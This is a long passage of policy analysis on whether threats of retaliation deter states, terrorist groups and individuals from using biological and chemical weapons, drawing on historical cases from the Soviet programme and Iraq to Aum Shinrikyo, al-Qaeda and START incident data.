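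The government's public explanation was that biological weapons had unpredictable effects and little military value. Koblentz argues that officials also worried that the weapons were powerful and easy for other countries to obtain. A United Nations study that year put the cost of causing one civilian casualty per square kilometre at about $2,000 with conventional weapons, $800 with nuclear weapons and $1 with biological weapons. Nobody knows how the study team arrived at these figures. But a weapon anywhere near that cheap would mainly help countries that, unlike the United States, could not afford the alternatives.

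Nuclear weapons made it easier for Nixon to end the American offensive programme, because his government did not think it needed biological weapons to kill civilians on a huge scale or to deter a biological attack. His speechwriter William Safire remembered asking whether the country should keep a few germs as a deterrent, and Nixon answering, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em." Britain had already ended its offensive programme in the 1950s, as it acquired a nuclear arsenal.

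Deterrence mattered in the American case mainly because it made Americans feel safe without biological weapons. No foreign government had to threaten Nixon into giving them up. The case is therefore little evidence of whether fear of retaliation would stop a government that wanted to use them. It does suggest that some countries forgo biological weapons because they have a nuclear deterrent, their own or an ally's, that they consider better. A small country without either kind of deterrent does not have that option.

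Scientists at the Central Intelligence Agency disobeyed Nixon's order by keeping a small stock of toxins that they should have destroyed. A congressional investigation exposed the stock only in 1975.

### The Soviet programme

A nuclear arsenal is not enough to make a state give up biological weapons. The Soviet Union had one, yet shortly after Nixon's announcement it decided to expand its biological programme dramatically and develop a new generation of weapons. It joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975 and continued the programme. Koblentz notes that the Soviet Union had also begun new work in the 1920s, after the Geneva Protocol, and suggests that the treaties may even have encouraged the programmes. A government that expects its rivals to disarm may see more advantage in keeping the weapon.

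The Soviet Union developed biological weapons for use against cities and farming as well as armies. The scholar John Steinbruner thought Soviet planners might have hoped to weaken the cities of Western Europe so that an army could occupy them. That war never happened, so the absence of a Soviet biological attack on Western Europe is weak evidence about whether threats would have prevented one.

Threats did not stop the development work. Supporters of treaty inspections argue that even a small chance of detection would deter cheating, because the consequences of discovery would outweigh the benefit. Koblentz replies that this assumes the weapons are of little use, and a government that disagrees may accept the risk. Soviet leaders could also expect discovery to be slow and the penalties modest. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government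 blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the military cause only in 1992. The United States first formally reported Soviet violations of the convention in January 1984. Better information came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a major Soviet weapons institute, defected to Britain.

The British and American governments put pressure on Mikhail Gorbachev, and in May 1990 he issued a secret decree to halt research, development and testing at Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organisation that made biological weapons. According to Koblentz, its head, General Yury Kalinin, inserted a loophole that allowed funding to continue. Kalinin then withheld the decree from the directors of his institutes, who could act only on orders from headquarters. The main effect was to hide the work better from civilians in the Kremlin. Jack Matlock, the American ambassador at the time, thought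 that the people at the top "probably did not know everything".

The decision rule treats a state as a single attacker who weighs gains and losses. But a threat of sanctions or air strikes is aimed at the leader, and an official whose career depends on the programme may fear its closure more than the threatened punishment. This is a problem for the idea that threats restrain states. The CIA's toxins are a much smaller example of the same problem, which applies more to development than to a large attack, since an attack would probably need the leader's approval.

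### Iraq in 1991

Supporters of deterrence often cite Iraq, because Saddam Hussein had biological weapons, was losing a war and had already used chemical weapons against Iran and Iraqi Kurds. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash programme to produce biological weapons and filled bombs and missile warheads with them.

On 9 January 1991, a week before an American-led coalition went to war with Iraq, US Secretary of State James Baker met the Iraqi foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, in Geneva. He brought a letter in which President George H. W. Bush warned that Iraq would pay "a terrible price" if it used chemical or biological weapons, destroyed Kuwait's oil fields or carried out terrorist attacks on the coalition. Baker added that if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons, the Americans would aim to remove the regime as well as free Kuwait.

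Baker wrote in his 1995 memoir, *The Politics of Diplomacy*, that he had "purposely left the impression" that Iraq might face nuclear retaliation. Bush had decided in December 1990 that American forces would not respond with nuclear or chemical weapons even if Iraq used chemical ones. He thought threatening the regime was a better deterrent.

Iraq fired missiles with conventional warheads at Israel and Saudi Arabia but did not use its chemical or biological ones. Aziz later told Rolf Ekeus, who led the United Nations inspectors, that Iraq had understood Baker to be threatening a nuclear attack. If this is true, a nuclear bluff deterred Iraq from using those weapons.

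That explanation may be too simple. Iraqi forces set fire to Kuwait's oil wells, although the same letter had threatened the same response if they did. Barry Schneider, who directed the US Air Force's Counterproliferation Center, examined this mixed record in a 2009 study, *Deterrence and Saddam Hussein*. Aziz also had a motive for his account, since it was less embarrassing to say that nuclear weapons had deterred Iraq than to admit that its own weapons might not have worked. The coalition controlled the air and finished the ground war in 100 hours, which left Iraqi commanders little opportunity for a biological attack.

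Captured Iraqi records give better evidence, because Saddam and his advisers were talking to each other and had less reason to mislead foreigners. Benjamin Buch and Scott Sagan's *Our Red Lines and Theirs* (2013) uses these records to argue that Saddam was keeping his chemical and biological weapons as a last resort in case his enemies tried to destroy his regime or used such weapons first. The coalition stopped well short of Baghdad, so he never reached that point. On this account, American restraint mattered as well as American threats, which fits Schelling's point about assurances. If Bush had set out to overthrow Saddam from the start, the threat to do so would have lost its force.

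Koblentz's account of Iraq's plans fits this conclusion. Iraq held back a secret reserve of mobile missiles with chemical and biological warheads. Their commanders had advance permission to launch if a nuclear weapon hit Baghdad or if they lost contact with the leadership. The second condition was dangerous because an ordinary air raid on Iraqi communications might have set off a biological attack without a new order from Saddam. The coalition was bombing those communications without knowing about this permission, which Israel and the United States learned of only in 1995.

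### Do biological weapons deter attack?

Saddam apparently hoped that his weapons would protect him. The political scientist Susan Martin argued in 2002 that biological weapons can protect many governments. She reasoned that because they can kill as many people as nuclear weapons and are easier to acquire, even small states could use them to deter threats to their vital interests and keep major powers from intervening. She expected this "biological revolution" to affect world politics even more than the nuclear one.

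Koblentz argues that to deter a nuclear power, a country must be sure it can still do unacceptable damage in return after a surprise attack. Nuclear weapons give that assurance because their effects are well understood and there is no effective defence against them. Biological weapons, by contrast, act slowly and depend on conditions that the retaliating country cannot choose, and the target can reduce the harm with vaccines, drugs and masks.

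Secrecy also weakens deterrence. A country has to reveal its weapons for them to deter an enemy, but revealing them lets the enemy prepare. Iraq's reserve could not deter anybody because nobody outside Iraq knew about it. North Korea reportedly behaved aggressively in the late 1960s because it thought its new chemical and biological weapons would prevent a strong American response. The Americans did not know about the weapons and responded forcefully, after which the North Korean leaders moderated their behaviour.

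Martin could answer that vague suspicion is sometimes enough to deter. Koblentz says that American planners worried about opponents using biological weapons to keep US forces out of the Middle East or north-east Asia. But in 2003 the Bush administration believed that Iraq had biological weapons, vaccinated more than 500,000 military personnel against smallpox and invaded anyway, which counts heavily against that answer. Koblentz accepts that biological weapons may deter a biological attack through the threat of retaliation in kind, or contribute to a country's general deterrence.

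If Martin is right, governments will acquire biological weapons mainly for protection and keep them in reserve. Koblentz thinks the weapons appeal mostly to governments that want to overturn the existing order, because they depend on surprise and leave buildings and roads intact. He also worries that they may provoke war, because an anonymous attacker could make another country look responsible, and a government that fears an untraceable attack may strike first. In 1998 the Clinton administration fired cruise missiles at a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan because it suspected a link to chemical weapons for al-Qaeda.

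In the NTI collection, Emma Curran and Nir Eyal argue separately against engineered pathogens that spread very easily, evade immunity and kill a large share of those they infect. A government that released one would probably kill its own citizens and leaders, even if it did so on the other side of the world. Other governments know this, so they would not believe a threat to release it. They also have no reason to match a rival's stockpile, because the rival could not use it without endangering itself. A government with such a pathogen therefore gains nothing from it and risks an accident or a theft. Curran and Eyal propose telling every government this openly, so that each one knows the others know it too.

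They consider the objection that a country might vaccinate its own people before using a pandemic weapon. They answer that even if the vaccine saved 97 per cent, the other 3 per cent could die, or 1.5 million people in a country of 50 million, along with many people in friendly countries. They admit that a government facing genocide might accept such a loss, and that a nearly perfect vaccine would remove this reason not to use the weapon. Better vaccines could therefore make a pandemic weapon more attractive.

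Another objection is that a government might pretend to be reckless, or build a system that releases the pathogen automatically if an enemy attacks. Curran and Eyal think that a convincing reputation for recklessness would take years of behaviour that is very harmful to the government itself. An automatic system could destroy its owner after a false alarm, and if the owner can switch it off, the enemy has less reason to fear it.

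The risk that a contagious weapon will spread back to the attacker's own population should deter a government that cares about its people and understands epidemics. But states have developed smallpox and plague, both contagious, as weapons, which gives some reason to doubt that governments always meet both conditions. The Soviet government may have thought that distance and vaccination would protect it, or its weapons scientists may never have had to address the risk. The risk also does nothing to discourage weapons such as anthrax, which does not spread readily from person to person and has been a more common choice.

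### Nuclear threats and the commitment trap

A government planning an attack with anthrax has no epidemic at home to fear, so threats from other countries matter more. The nuclear powers have different policies on whether they might answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons:

| Country | Stated position |
|---|---|
| United States | In 2010 it promised not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states that keep to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but reserved the right to revise the promise if the biological threat grew. The 2022 review kept a nuclear role against a narrow range of non-nuclear strategic attacks. |
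| United Kingdom | It makes a similar promise and, since 2021, has reserved the right to review it in response to chemical, biological or emerging threats. |
| France | It threatens nuclear retaliation for attacks on its "vital interests", which it does not define precisely. |
| Russia | It lists an attack on itself or its allies with any weapon of mass destruction among the grounds for nuclear use. |
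| India | It has a no-first-use policy but, since 2003, has kept the option of nuclear retaliation for a major biological or chemical attack. |
| North Korea | Its 2022 law permits nuclear use in response to an attack with any weapon of mass destruction. |
| China | It promises never to use nuclear weapons first, whatever the circumstances. |

Sagan had objected to threats of nuclear retaliation for chemical or biological attacks before he worked on the Iraqi records. In *The Commitment Trap* (2000) he argued that a president who makes such a threat will feel pressure to carry it out if the attack comes, for fear that nobody will believe the next one. The threat may therefore reduce the risk of a biological attack but increase the risk of nuclear war.

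A nuclear threat can make a biological attack less likely and still make nuclear use more likely. Suppose, using invented numbers, that without a threat the chance of a biological attack is 10 per cent, and the chance that the victim would respond with nuclear weapons if attacked is also 10 per cent. The chance of nuclear use is then 1 per cent. If a threat halves the chance of an attack to 5 per cent but raises the chance of a nuclear response to 50 per cent, the chance of nuclear use rises to 2.5 per cent. Whether the threat is worth making depends on how many people each kind of attack would kill. Sagan preferred to threaten an overwhelming conventional response, which a president could carry out with less hesitation.

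A defender can try to avoid the trap by staying vague, as Baker did. Because Iraq held back, Bush never had to choose between acting on Baker's hint and abandoning it. But Baker revealed in his memoir that the hint had been empty, which presumably makes the same tactic less convincing to later opponents. Vague threats are also risky when nobody is sure that an attack has taken place. The Nautilus Institute's *Asia-Pacific Perspective on Biological Weapons and Nuclear Deterrence in the Pandemic Era* includes a warning that governments could mistake a natural outbreak for a deliberate attack, or use one to hide an attack, and that nuclear escalation might follow.

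### How far governments climbed after chemical attacks

No government has faced a large, proven biological attack since 1945, so the nearest evidence on how victims and their allies would respond comes from chemical weapons. Experts generally think chemical weapons have little military use, yet these weapons have killed thousands of people since the treaty banning them opened for signature in 1993 (Erath, 2026, *Time To Fund the OPCW*), so low military value does not guarantee restraint.

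In August 2013 the Syrian army fired rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin at suburbs of Damascus. The American government estimated that more than 1,400 people died. President Obama, who had called chemical weapons a "red line" a year earlier, prepared air strikes. He called them off when Russia and the United States agreed a plan under which Syria joined the chemical weapons treaty and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. The threat of a strike got most of Syria's arsenal out of the country but did not end the attacks, because Syrian forces kept some sarin and went on dropping chlorine.

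After another sarin attack killed dozens of people in April 2017, the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at the airbase it was launched from. A year later, after an attack on the town of Douma, American, British and French forces struck three sites linked to the chemical programme. Syria carried out far fewer chemical attacks after that, but by then the government had won back most of the areas it had been attacking. Koblentz (2026) reports in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that the United States has since halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

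Russia faced milder responses. In March 2018 Russian agents tried to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian officer who had spied for Britain, with a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. He survived, but the agent later killed a local woman, Dawn Sturgess. Britain expelled 23 Russian diplomats, more than 20 other countries expelled over 100 more, and the United States imposed sanctions. Exposure and sanctions, the two mildest responses, did not stop the poisonings. In 2020 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill from a nerve agent of the same family. He survived, but died in a Russian prison camp in February 2024.

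Five European governments concluded in February 2026 that a frog toxin had killed Alexei Navalny, according to Radio Svoboda's *В ЄС оголосили санкції проти шести росіян через причетність до отруєння*, a Ukrainian-language article about the European Union's sanctions on six Russians over the case. Britain sanctioned nine Russian people and organisations in July (ABC News, *UK sanctions Russian labs and people over chemical weapons used on Navalny*, 2026). The Biological Weapons Convention covers toxins, and *Breaking (Bad) Biotech* (Giordano, 2026) discusses the killing in connection with that treaty. If the five governments are right, Russia used a biological weapon as the treaty defines it, and the response took more than two years and went no further than sanctions.

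Syria suffered air strikes, but Russia did not. The number of deaths explains some of the difference, since one or two murders would hardly justify a war. But Russia also has nuclear weapons, and a state that can hit back has less reason to fear severe retaliation, even when investigators identify it with confidence. An attacker that uses a biological weapon for assassination can probably expect mild retaliation at most.

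### Current accusations

The American government thinks that at least two countries still have offensive programmes. In its April 2025 compliance report, which covers 2024, the U.S. State Department (2025) says that Russia absorbed the Soviet programme instead of dismantling it, and can now produce and use biological weapons for a range of military purposes. It points to expensive renovation at a military institute that worked on weapons in Soviet times, in Sergiyev Posad, near Moscow. Every year Russia tells the other treaty members that it has "nothing new to declare" about its biodefence research. In 2024 the United States held no talks with Russia about the violations, but it imposed sanctions on Russian government bodies and companies connected with chemical and biological weapons.

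The State Department judges that North Korea has had biological weapons capabilities since at least the 1960s and runs a national offensive programme, although it joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1987. North Korea last reported to the other members in 1990, when it declared that it had nothing to report.

The findings on Iran and China are weaker. The State Department says that Iran has not given up its intention to research biological agents for offensive purposes, and could use its civilian and defensive work to produce them if its leaders asked. The department does not know whether Iran's leaders have ordered officials to keep that option open. It believes that China had an offensive programme from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s, but cannot tell whether China destroyed what was left of it. It is also concerned about Chinese military research on toxins.

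These are the judgements of one government, which has published little of the evidence behind them and was badly wrong about Iraq in 2003. The Center for the Study of Weapons of Mass Destruction notes that no public reporting shows any country maintaining a large programme. Independent observers can rarely settle such questions. In October 2026 Russian officials gave conflicting accounts of the death of an employee at a plague research institute, according to the Atlantic Council's *Five things to know about the death at Russia’s anti-plague laboratory* (2026). The death may have had nothing to do with weapons, but the conflicting accounts make it harder for outsiders to rule out a link.

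If the accusations against Russia and North Korea are correct, the ladder has not led either government to give up its programme, though it may still discourage them from a large attack.

### Why non-use cannot prove that deterrence worked

Deterrence is one possible explanation for the absence of large biological attacks by states since 1945. Governments may instead have thought the weapons unreliable, preferred nuclear weapons, feared infecting their own people or shared the widespread revulsion at spreading disease. Some may have had no occasion to use them. The record would also omit any small attack that everybody mistook for a natural outbreak.

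A rough calculation suggests how strongly the years without a large biological attack by a state support the view that threats of retaliation work. Suppose that the chance of such an attack would be 1 per cent each year without threats, and that effective threats cut it to 0.1 per cent. The chance of 80 years without an attack is then about 45 per cent without threats and 92 per cent with them. Somebody who began with even odds on whether threats work should move to about two to one in favour. These numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out every other explanation for the absence of attacks, each of which would weaken the conclusion.

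Koblentz observes that in the twentieth century the side that started the fighting was always the first to use lethal chemical weapons. Italy used them in Ethiopia and Japan used them in China, against opponents who could not retaliate in kind. Neither used them on any scale against Britain or the United States, which could have done so. Fear of retaliation can explain this difference, while revulsion and doubts about military value cannot easily explain it. Japan's biological attacks were also mainly against China.

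This is fairly good evidence that retaliation matters to states, though it comes mostly from open warfare, where the victim knew who was attacking.

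## The record of groups and individuals

Governments that built biological weapons mostly stored them without using them, but the few groups that thought they had a working weapon usually tried to use it, and usually failed. Five questions about each attacker help show whether fear of a response could have made a difference: what it owned or valued that others could threaten, whether it expected investigators to catch it, whether it hid or claimed the act, whether fear changed its conduct, and what finally stopped it.

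### The Rajneesh movement

In 1981 followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh bought a ranch of about 64,000 acres in Oregon and began building a town on it. They quarrelled with their neighbours over land use, and in 1984 some of the movement's leaders set out to win control of the county government in the November election. They brought in thousands of homeless people as voters and planned to make local people too ill to vote. In September and October, as a trial run, members contaminated restaurant salad bars in The Dalles, the county's main town, with salmonella. At least 751 people fell ill and 45 went to hospital, but nobody died.

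The movement had land, a town, businesses, thousands of members and a leader whose right to stay in the United States was already in doubt. Its leaders seem to have expected to get away with the attack. Making voters ill would help them only if nobody suspected a plot, so they kept quiet, and state health officials at first blamed restaurant workers. Fear of arrest was probably not why the attackers didn't repeat the poisoning on election day, since county officials had by then blocked their attempt to register the homeless voters.

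Investigators solved the case after the commune's leaders fell out. In September 1985 Rajneesh's secretary, Ma Anand Sheela, left for Europe, and Rajneesh publicly accused her of the poisoning. Police then found the same strain of salmonella in a laboratory at the ranch. Sheela spent more than two years in prison, Rajneesh left the country under a plea agreement on immigration charges, and the commune broke up.

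This group should have been about as easy to deter as a small state. The response destroyed it, so L, the loss in the decision rule, was large. The leaders attacked because they thought the chance of being traced was close to zero, and for a year nobody traced the attack to them.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made the most extensive attempt by any known group to build biological weapons, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. The cult began as a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s, and by 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, about two dozen properties there and offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. Its founder, Shoko Asahara, predicted the end of the world. At first he taught that his followers could prevent it, later that only they would survive it, and finally that they should bring it about.

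The cult turned to mass attacks after Asahara and his followers stood for parliament in February 1990 and all lost badly. According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*, members set up laboratories that spring and tried to poison people in Tokyo to punish them for rejecting the cult. They drove trucks past parliament, the Imperial Palace, an airport and two American naval bases, spraying what they believed to be botulinum toxin. Nobody seems to have fallen ill, and the police did not notice. Further attempts in 1993, with the same toxin and with anthrax, also failed.

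Aum worked in secret, and fear of discovery affected how it worked. Bleek thinks it avoided buying microbes from legitimate collections because investigators might have traced the purchase. In the autumn of 1990 the police arrested three members of the leadership for fraud over a land purchase. The police did not know that the cult was building a chemical weapons plant on the land, but Aum's leaders expected a raid and dismantled their chemical and biological facilities. They did not revive the biological work until 1992.

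The former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig and his colleagues learned much of this by interviewing imprisoned Aum members. Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports their finding that Japanese police were "remarkably lax" in pursuing Aum, but that occasional police action made the cult shelve its weapons programmes several times. The police never threatened to punish anyone for making biological weapons. Although the cult expected the end of the world, its leaders stopped because they feared losing their equipment and their freedom before they were ready.

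The police could have made much more use of this fear. In November 1989 cult members murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer acting for members' families, along with his wife and baby son, and the case stayed unsolved for almost six years. Neighbours complained about the smell when the cult sprayed its anthrax from a rooftop in 1993. Police officers collected samples, but nobody tested them until 1995. According to the columnist David Ignatius, quoted in Lawfare, the police also had evidence of chemical weapons but could not prosecute because no Japanese law specifically banned making poison gas. Bleek concludes that the lack of consequences emboldened the cult.

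In March 1995 the threat of a police raid provoked an attack instead of deterring one. Asahara learned that a raid was likely and ordered an attack on the Tokyo subway with sarin, a nerve agent, probably to cause enough chaos to prevent the raid. The attack killed 13 people and injured thousands on 20 March, and the raids began two days later. Holding back could no longer save Asahara's organisation once he was sure that the police were coming.

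The courts sentenced Asahara and 12 followers to death, and Japan executed them in July 2018. At his trial, Asahara had said that his disciples committed the crimes without him, which suggests that he was not indifferent to punishment.

### Al-Qaeda before and after Afghanistan

Unlike Aum, al-Qaeda talked openly about wanting weapons of mass destruction. Osama bin Laden said in 1998 that acquiring them was a religious duty. Until late 2001 the group had training camps, a headquarters and a Taliban government that protected it, all of which the United States could attack. The United States had warned the Taliban that it would hold them responsible for al-Qaeda's attacks, but the group still struck New York and Washington. Its leaders either did not believe the threat or thought the attacks were worth the retaliation.

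American forces then discovered laboratories, writings on chemical and biological warfare, plans for making nerve agents and videotapes of cyanide experiments, according to Harmouch's *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism* (2026). She argues that these discoveries disproved the idea that the group's interest was theoretical or exaggerated. Al-Qaeda had recruited a Pakistani microbiologist and a Malaysian biology graduate, Yazid Sufaat, to work on anthrax, but no public evidence shows that it ever had a usable biological weapon.

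The invasion ended this programme without changing anyone's mind about its value. Al-Qaeda lost its laboratories, its scientists scattered, and Malaysian police arrested Sufaat when he came home in December 2001. In the terms used here, this was blocking. It was an unusually expensive way to block a weapons programme, and it worked because the programme operated from fixed locations.

Bin Laden himself attempted deterrence in November 2001, during the American bombing of Afghanistan. He told a Pakistani journalist that al-Qaeda might answer a chemical or nuclear attack in kind and added, "We have the weapons as deterrent." Peter Bergen, a journalist who has written about al-Qaeda for decades, examines such statements in CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of a research centre at West Point. He thinks bin Laden's claims to have nuclear material were almost certainly false.

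The group's interest survived the loss of its base. In May 2003 a Saudi cleric issued a religious ruling permitting the use of such weapons against American civilians. According to former CIA director George Tenet's memoir, bin Laden's deputy Zawahiri called off a poison gas attack on the New York subway the same year because he wanted "something better". If that is right, he cancelled the attack out of ambition rather than fear. In Britain Kamel Bourgass, a militant with links to the group, tried to make ricin, a poison from castor beans, and went to prison.

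Al-Qaeda's Iraqi branch did use chemicals, setting off bombs with tanks of chlorine attached from late 2006 to mid-2007. Charles Faddis, who led the CIA's operations against the bombers, told Bergen that the explosions killed people but the chlorine did not. American forces guarded chlorine supplies and killed or captured many of the bombers, which again blocked the attacks rather than deterring them.

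### The Islamic State

The Iraqi branch grew into the Islamic State, which came closer to statehood than any other group discussed here. In 2014 it seized much of Syria and Iraq. Bergen puts its army at about 30,000 fighters and notes that it ruled and taxed more people than live in New York City. If groups escape deterrence because they have no territory, the Islamic State should have behaved cautiously.

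The Islamic State used chlorine bombs dozens of times against Iraqi soldiers and Syrian Kurdish forces. Between 2015 and 2017 it also made mustard gas and put it into bombs and rockets, though at lower concentrations than First World War armies used. It apparently worked on a biological toxin in 2014 for attacks in Europe, but carried out no such attacks. It seems to have said little in public about its chemical attacks, although it filmed and advertised many other killings.

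Holding territory probably did not deter the Islamic State from using chemical weapons because its enemies were already trying to take that territory. President Obama announced in September 2014 that the United States would "degrade and ultimately destroy" the group, and a large coalition was bombing it. Using chemical weapons could hardly make the response much worse. In 1991, Saddam Hussein could still hope to keep his regime if he held back, but the Islamic State had no such prospect. In its propaganda, the group also looked forward to a final battle between believers and their enemies, so some of its leaders may have welcomed escalation.

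Islamic State's weapons programme declined as the coalition attacked it directly. An air strike in January 2015 killed Abu Malik, an engineer who had worked in Saddam's chemical weapons programme. American special forces captured another of its weapons specialists in 2016, and Iraqi forces retook Mosul, the programme's main base, in 2017. Because the group held territory, more forceful military options were available against it, but they worked by destroying its ability to make weapons rather than as threats.

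### People acting alone

In the autumn of 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and members of Congress. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The letters carried slogans such as "Death to America", as if an Islamist group had sent them, and the first ones told the reader to take penicillin. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a researcher at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, who killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. Some scientists still dispute parts of the evidence.

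If the FBI is right, the attacker had a career, a home, a family and a scientific reputation to lose, and he took steps to mislead investigators. Fear of punishment did not stop him from attacking, but it shaped how he did it. Nobody knows why no more letters came after October. The case fits poorly with the idea that non-state attackers are outsiders with nothing to lose. The most skilled attacker on record would also be someone the government had hired to defend against such attacks.

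More recent cases involve ricin. In 2018 German police arrested a Tunisian Islamic State supporter in Cologne who had been making it, and a court later sentenced him to ten years in prison. In 2025 police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a doctor with links to the Islamic State's Afghan branch. He was carrying castor bean mash, which can be used to make ricin, but had not used it. In Britain, Axel Rudakubana, who murdered three girls at a dance class in Southport in July 2024, pleaded guilty in January 2025 to the murders and to producing ricin. Police found the ricin at his home but no evidence that he had used it. Prosecutors did not identify a political or religious cause behind the killings, so governments had no movement or sponsor to pressure.

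Bergen describes terrorists' ricin weapons as "almost invariably duds". Ricin does not spread from person to person, so these cases were much less dangerous than an attack with a contagious disease would be. They are mostly evidence of who is interested in biological weapons.

### What each attacker had to lose

| Attacker | What it could lose | Hid or claimed the attack | Effect of fearing a response | What stopped it |
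|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rajneesh leaders | Land, a town, members, freedom | Hid it | They kept the attack secret | A quarrel among the leaders, then prosecution |
| Aum Shinrikyo | Members, money, property, religious status | Hid it and blamed others | It closed its laboratories in 1990 but attacked in 1995 | Its own technical failures, then police raids |
| Al-Qaeda | A base and a host government until 2001 | Boasted of weapons it did not have | None that is clear | Invasion, arrests and killings |
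| Sender of the anthrax letters | If Ivins, a career, reputation and freedom | Hid it and pointed to others | He disguised the source | Unknown |
| Islamic State | Territory, an army, tax income | Apparently said little | None that is clear | Air strikes, captures and the loss of territory |

Deterrence failed against these attackers for different reasons. The Rajneesh leaders and the sender of the letters had a lot to lose but did not expect to be identified, so in the decision rule their L was high and their t was low. A better chance of tracing might well have stopped them. Better tracing would not have deterred the Islamic State, which fought in the open. A credible promise to spare it in return for restraint might have mattered in theory, but no government was willing to make one. Al-Qaeda's leaders either did not foresee the loss of their base or accepted it as a consequence of their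 other plans.

In 1990 Aum behaved like a nervous criminal organisation, but by March 1995 its leader thought he had nothing left to protect by waiting. A government assessing whether Aum could be deterred would have reached a different conclusion in 1990 than in 1995.

In all five cases the leaders tried at some point to protect themselves or their organisation through secrecy, false trails or flight. This is evidence against the claim that such people don't care about threats. The evidence that threats made any of them give up an attack is much weaker, and the best example is the pause in Aum's work after 1990.

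### Do groups fear losing supporters?

Some approaches in the deterrence literature rely on groups holding back for fear of disgusting the people they depend on. Aum would have had reason to fear this. After the police exposed its crimes in 1995, 80 to 90 per cent of its members left, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project. Many had known nothing about the crimes. Bleek says that about a dozen members of the inner circle carried out the attacks, while ordinary members who worked in the weapons plants often did not know what they were making.

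Aum Shinrikyo's leaders dealt with the risk of losing supporters by deceiving them, and they prepared a justification for those who knew about the killings. Asahara taught that an advanced believer could help a victim to a better rebirth by killing him. Tomomasa Nakagawa, a doctor whom Asahara chose to help murder the Sakamoto family, said he felt elated at being picked. Leaders who had taken part in a murder also found it difficult to leave. The Rajneesh leaders hid their attack from most of their followers too, and their guru denounced them when the truth came out.

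A few days before the sarin attack, an Aum member who had orders to release botulinum toxin at a subway station decided not to load the devices. Given the cult's record, the toxin would probably have done no harm, but his refusal still stopped the attack. This supports the idea that governments can try to influence individual members even when they cannot influence the leader.

Al-Qaeda gives the clearest sign that concern about public opinion affected a decision. In a letter from April 2011, which American forces found after they killed him, bin Laden advised his followers in Yemen to be careful about using poison until they had studied the likely political and media reaction. He did not forbid its use. The letter came after years in which the Iraqi branch's brutality had damaged the movement's reputation among Muslims.

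The Islamic State had seen the same history and drew the opposite lesson. It advertised its cruelty and, by Bergen's figures, still attracted about 40,000 recruits from around the Muslim world. A group that recruits from the small number of people who admire violence does not need wider approval. Fear of losing supporters therefore seems to restrain groups that want to lead a broad public, but to have little effect on those that rely on a few committed followers or can keep an attack secret. Biological weapons are unusually well suited to secret use, so that fear is a weak safeguard against them.

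### What incident databases add

Famous cases are a poor sample because they became famous for being alarming. Researchers at START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, tried to collect the less famous ones too. Their earlier dataset, Profiles of Incidents involving CBRN and Non-State Actors (POICN), covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. *Pick Your POICN* (Binder and Ackerman, 2021) introduced it with 517 events from 1990 to 2017, of which 224 involved the use of an agent. According to START, previous lists often covered only a narrow subject or made little effort to check that an event had happened.

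POICN defines an event broadly. Ackerman, Binder and Iarocci (2014), in *A Global Picture of Non-State Actors and CBRN*, set out three levels. A plot can be as little as a group discussing whether to look for a weapon. Possession means the group got hold of an agent but did not use it, and an attack means it used one. They left out people with purely criminal or personal motives, so a case like Southport would not appear unless investigators found an ideology behind it.

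The updated database has 593 events from 1990 to mid-2024, according to Binder (2025) in *Foundational Datasets*. About 130 of them (22 per cent) involved a biological agent, and about half of those involved a toxin rather than a living organism. Only 28 of the 284 actual or attempted attacks used a biological agent, so about four out of five biological events never reached an attempt. Since 2011 every biological attack or attempt in the database has used a toxin, which cannot start an epidemic. Binder describes sophisticated biological work as extremely uncommon and limited to criminals with inside access.

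Chemical attacks are more common, and they cluster around wars. At least 122 of the 284 attacks took place amid an insurgency, in countries such as Iraq, Syria, Afghanistan and Sri Lanka. Insurgents often have more money and a safer place to work than terrorist cells, and many hold territory, so they are the non-state attackers most like a government. They have repeatedly used chemical weapons but shown very little interest in biological ones. Difficulty, delay and the risk to their own side explain this better than fear of retaliation, which would apply to both kinds of weapon.

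The database suggests that needing popular support does not always keep a group from pursuing these weapons. Groups fighting for an ethnic or national cause, which usually claim to represent a people, account for 126 events and 56 attacks, more than any category except Islamists. Cults account for 44 events and 27 attacks. But there have been many more nationalist movements than violent cults, and the database omits groups that never considered these weapons, so the counts cannot show which kind of group is more likely to pursue them.

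Binder also knows of 32 plots that the plotters abandoned. In at least 12 of these, they went on to plan a conventional attack. A British couple who first considered ricin in 2016, for example, turned to a bomb. A cell in Sydney in 2017 gave up on a chemical attack, tried to get a bomb onto an aircraft and then went back to chemicals before the police caught it. People who switch from poison to explosives do so because they have concluded that explosives are easier, not because they fear prison, since bombers go to prison too. Binder points out that this creates a dilemma for governments, because making a difficult plot harder may push the plotters towards a bomb that works.

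All these numbers depend on what becomes public. START uses only open sources, and 21 per cent of its events are from the United States. Binder, discussing the related list of individual attackers, attributes the US share largely to the country's open courts. A single Chinese government report is the source for 22 of the 24 Chinese events in 35 years. Aum's first releases in 1990 went unnoticed, and would still be unknown if the cult had not later used sarin and its members had not talked. For a year after the Rajneesh attack, officials blamed the illnesses on poor hygiene.

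In a talk reported by START, Binder said that a high proportion of plots came to light through chance encounters with the police and relatively few through informants or undercover agents. If many plots are found by chance, others have probably gone undetected. But he also suspected that surveillance finds more plots than the public record suggests, because the authorities often do not disclose what led them to search a house.

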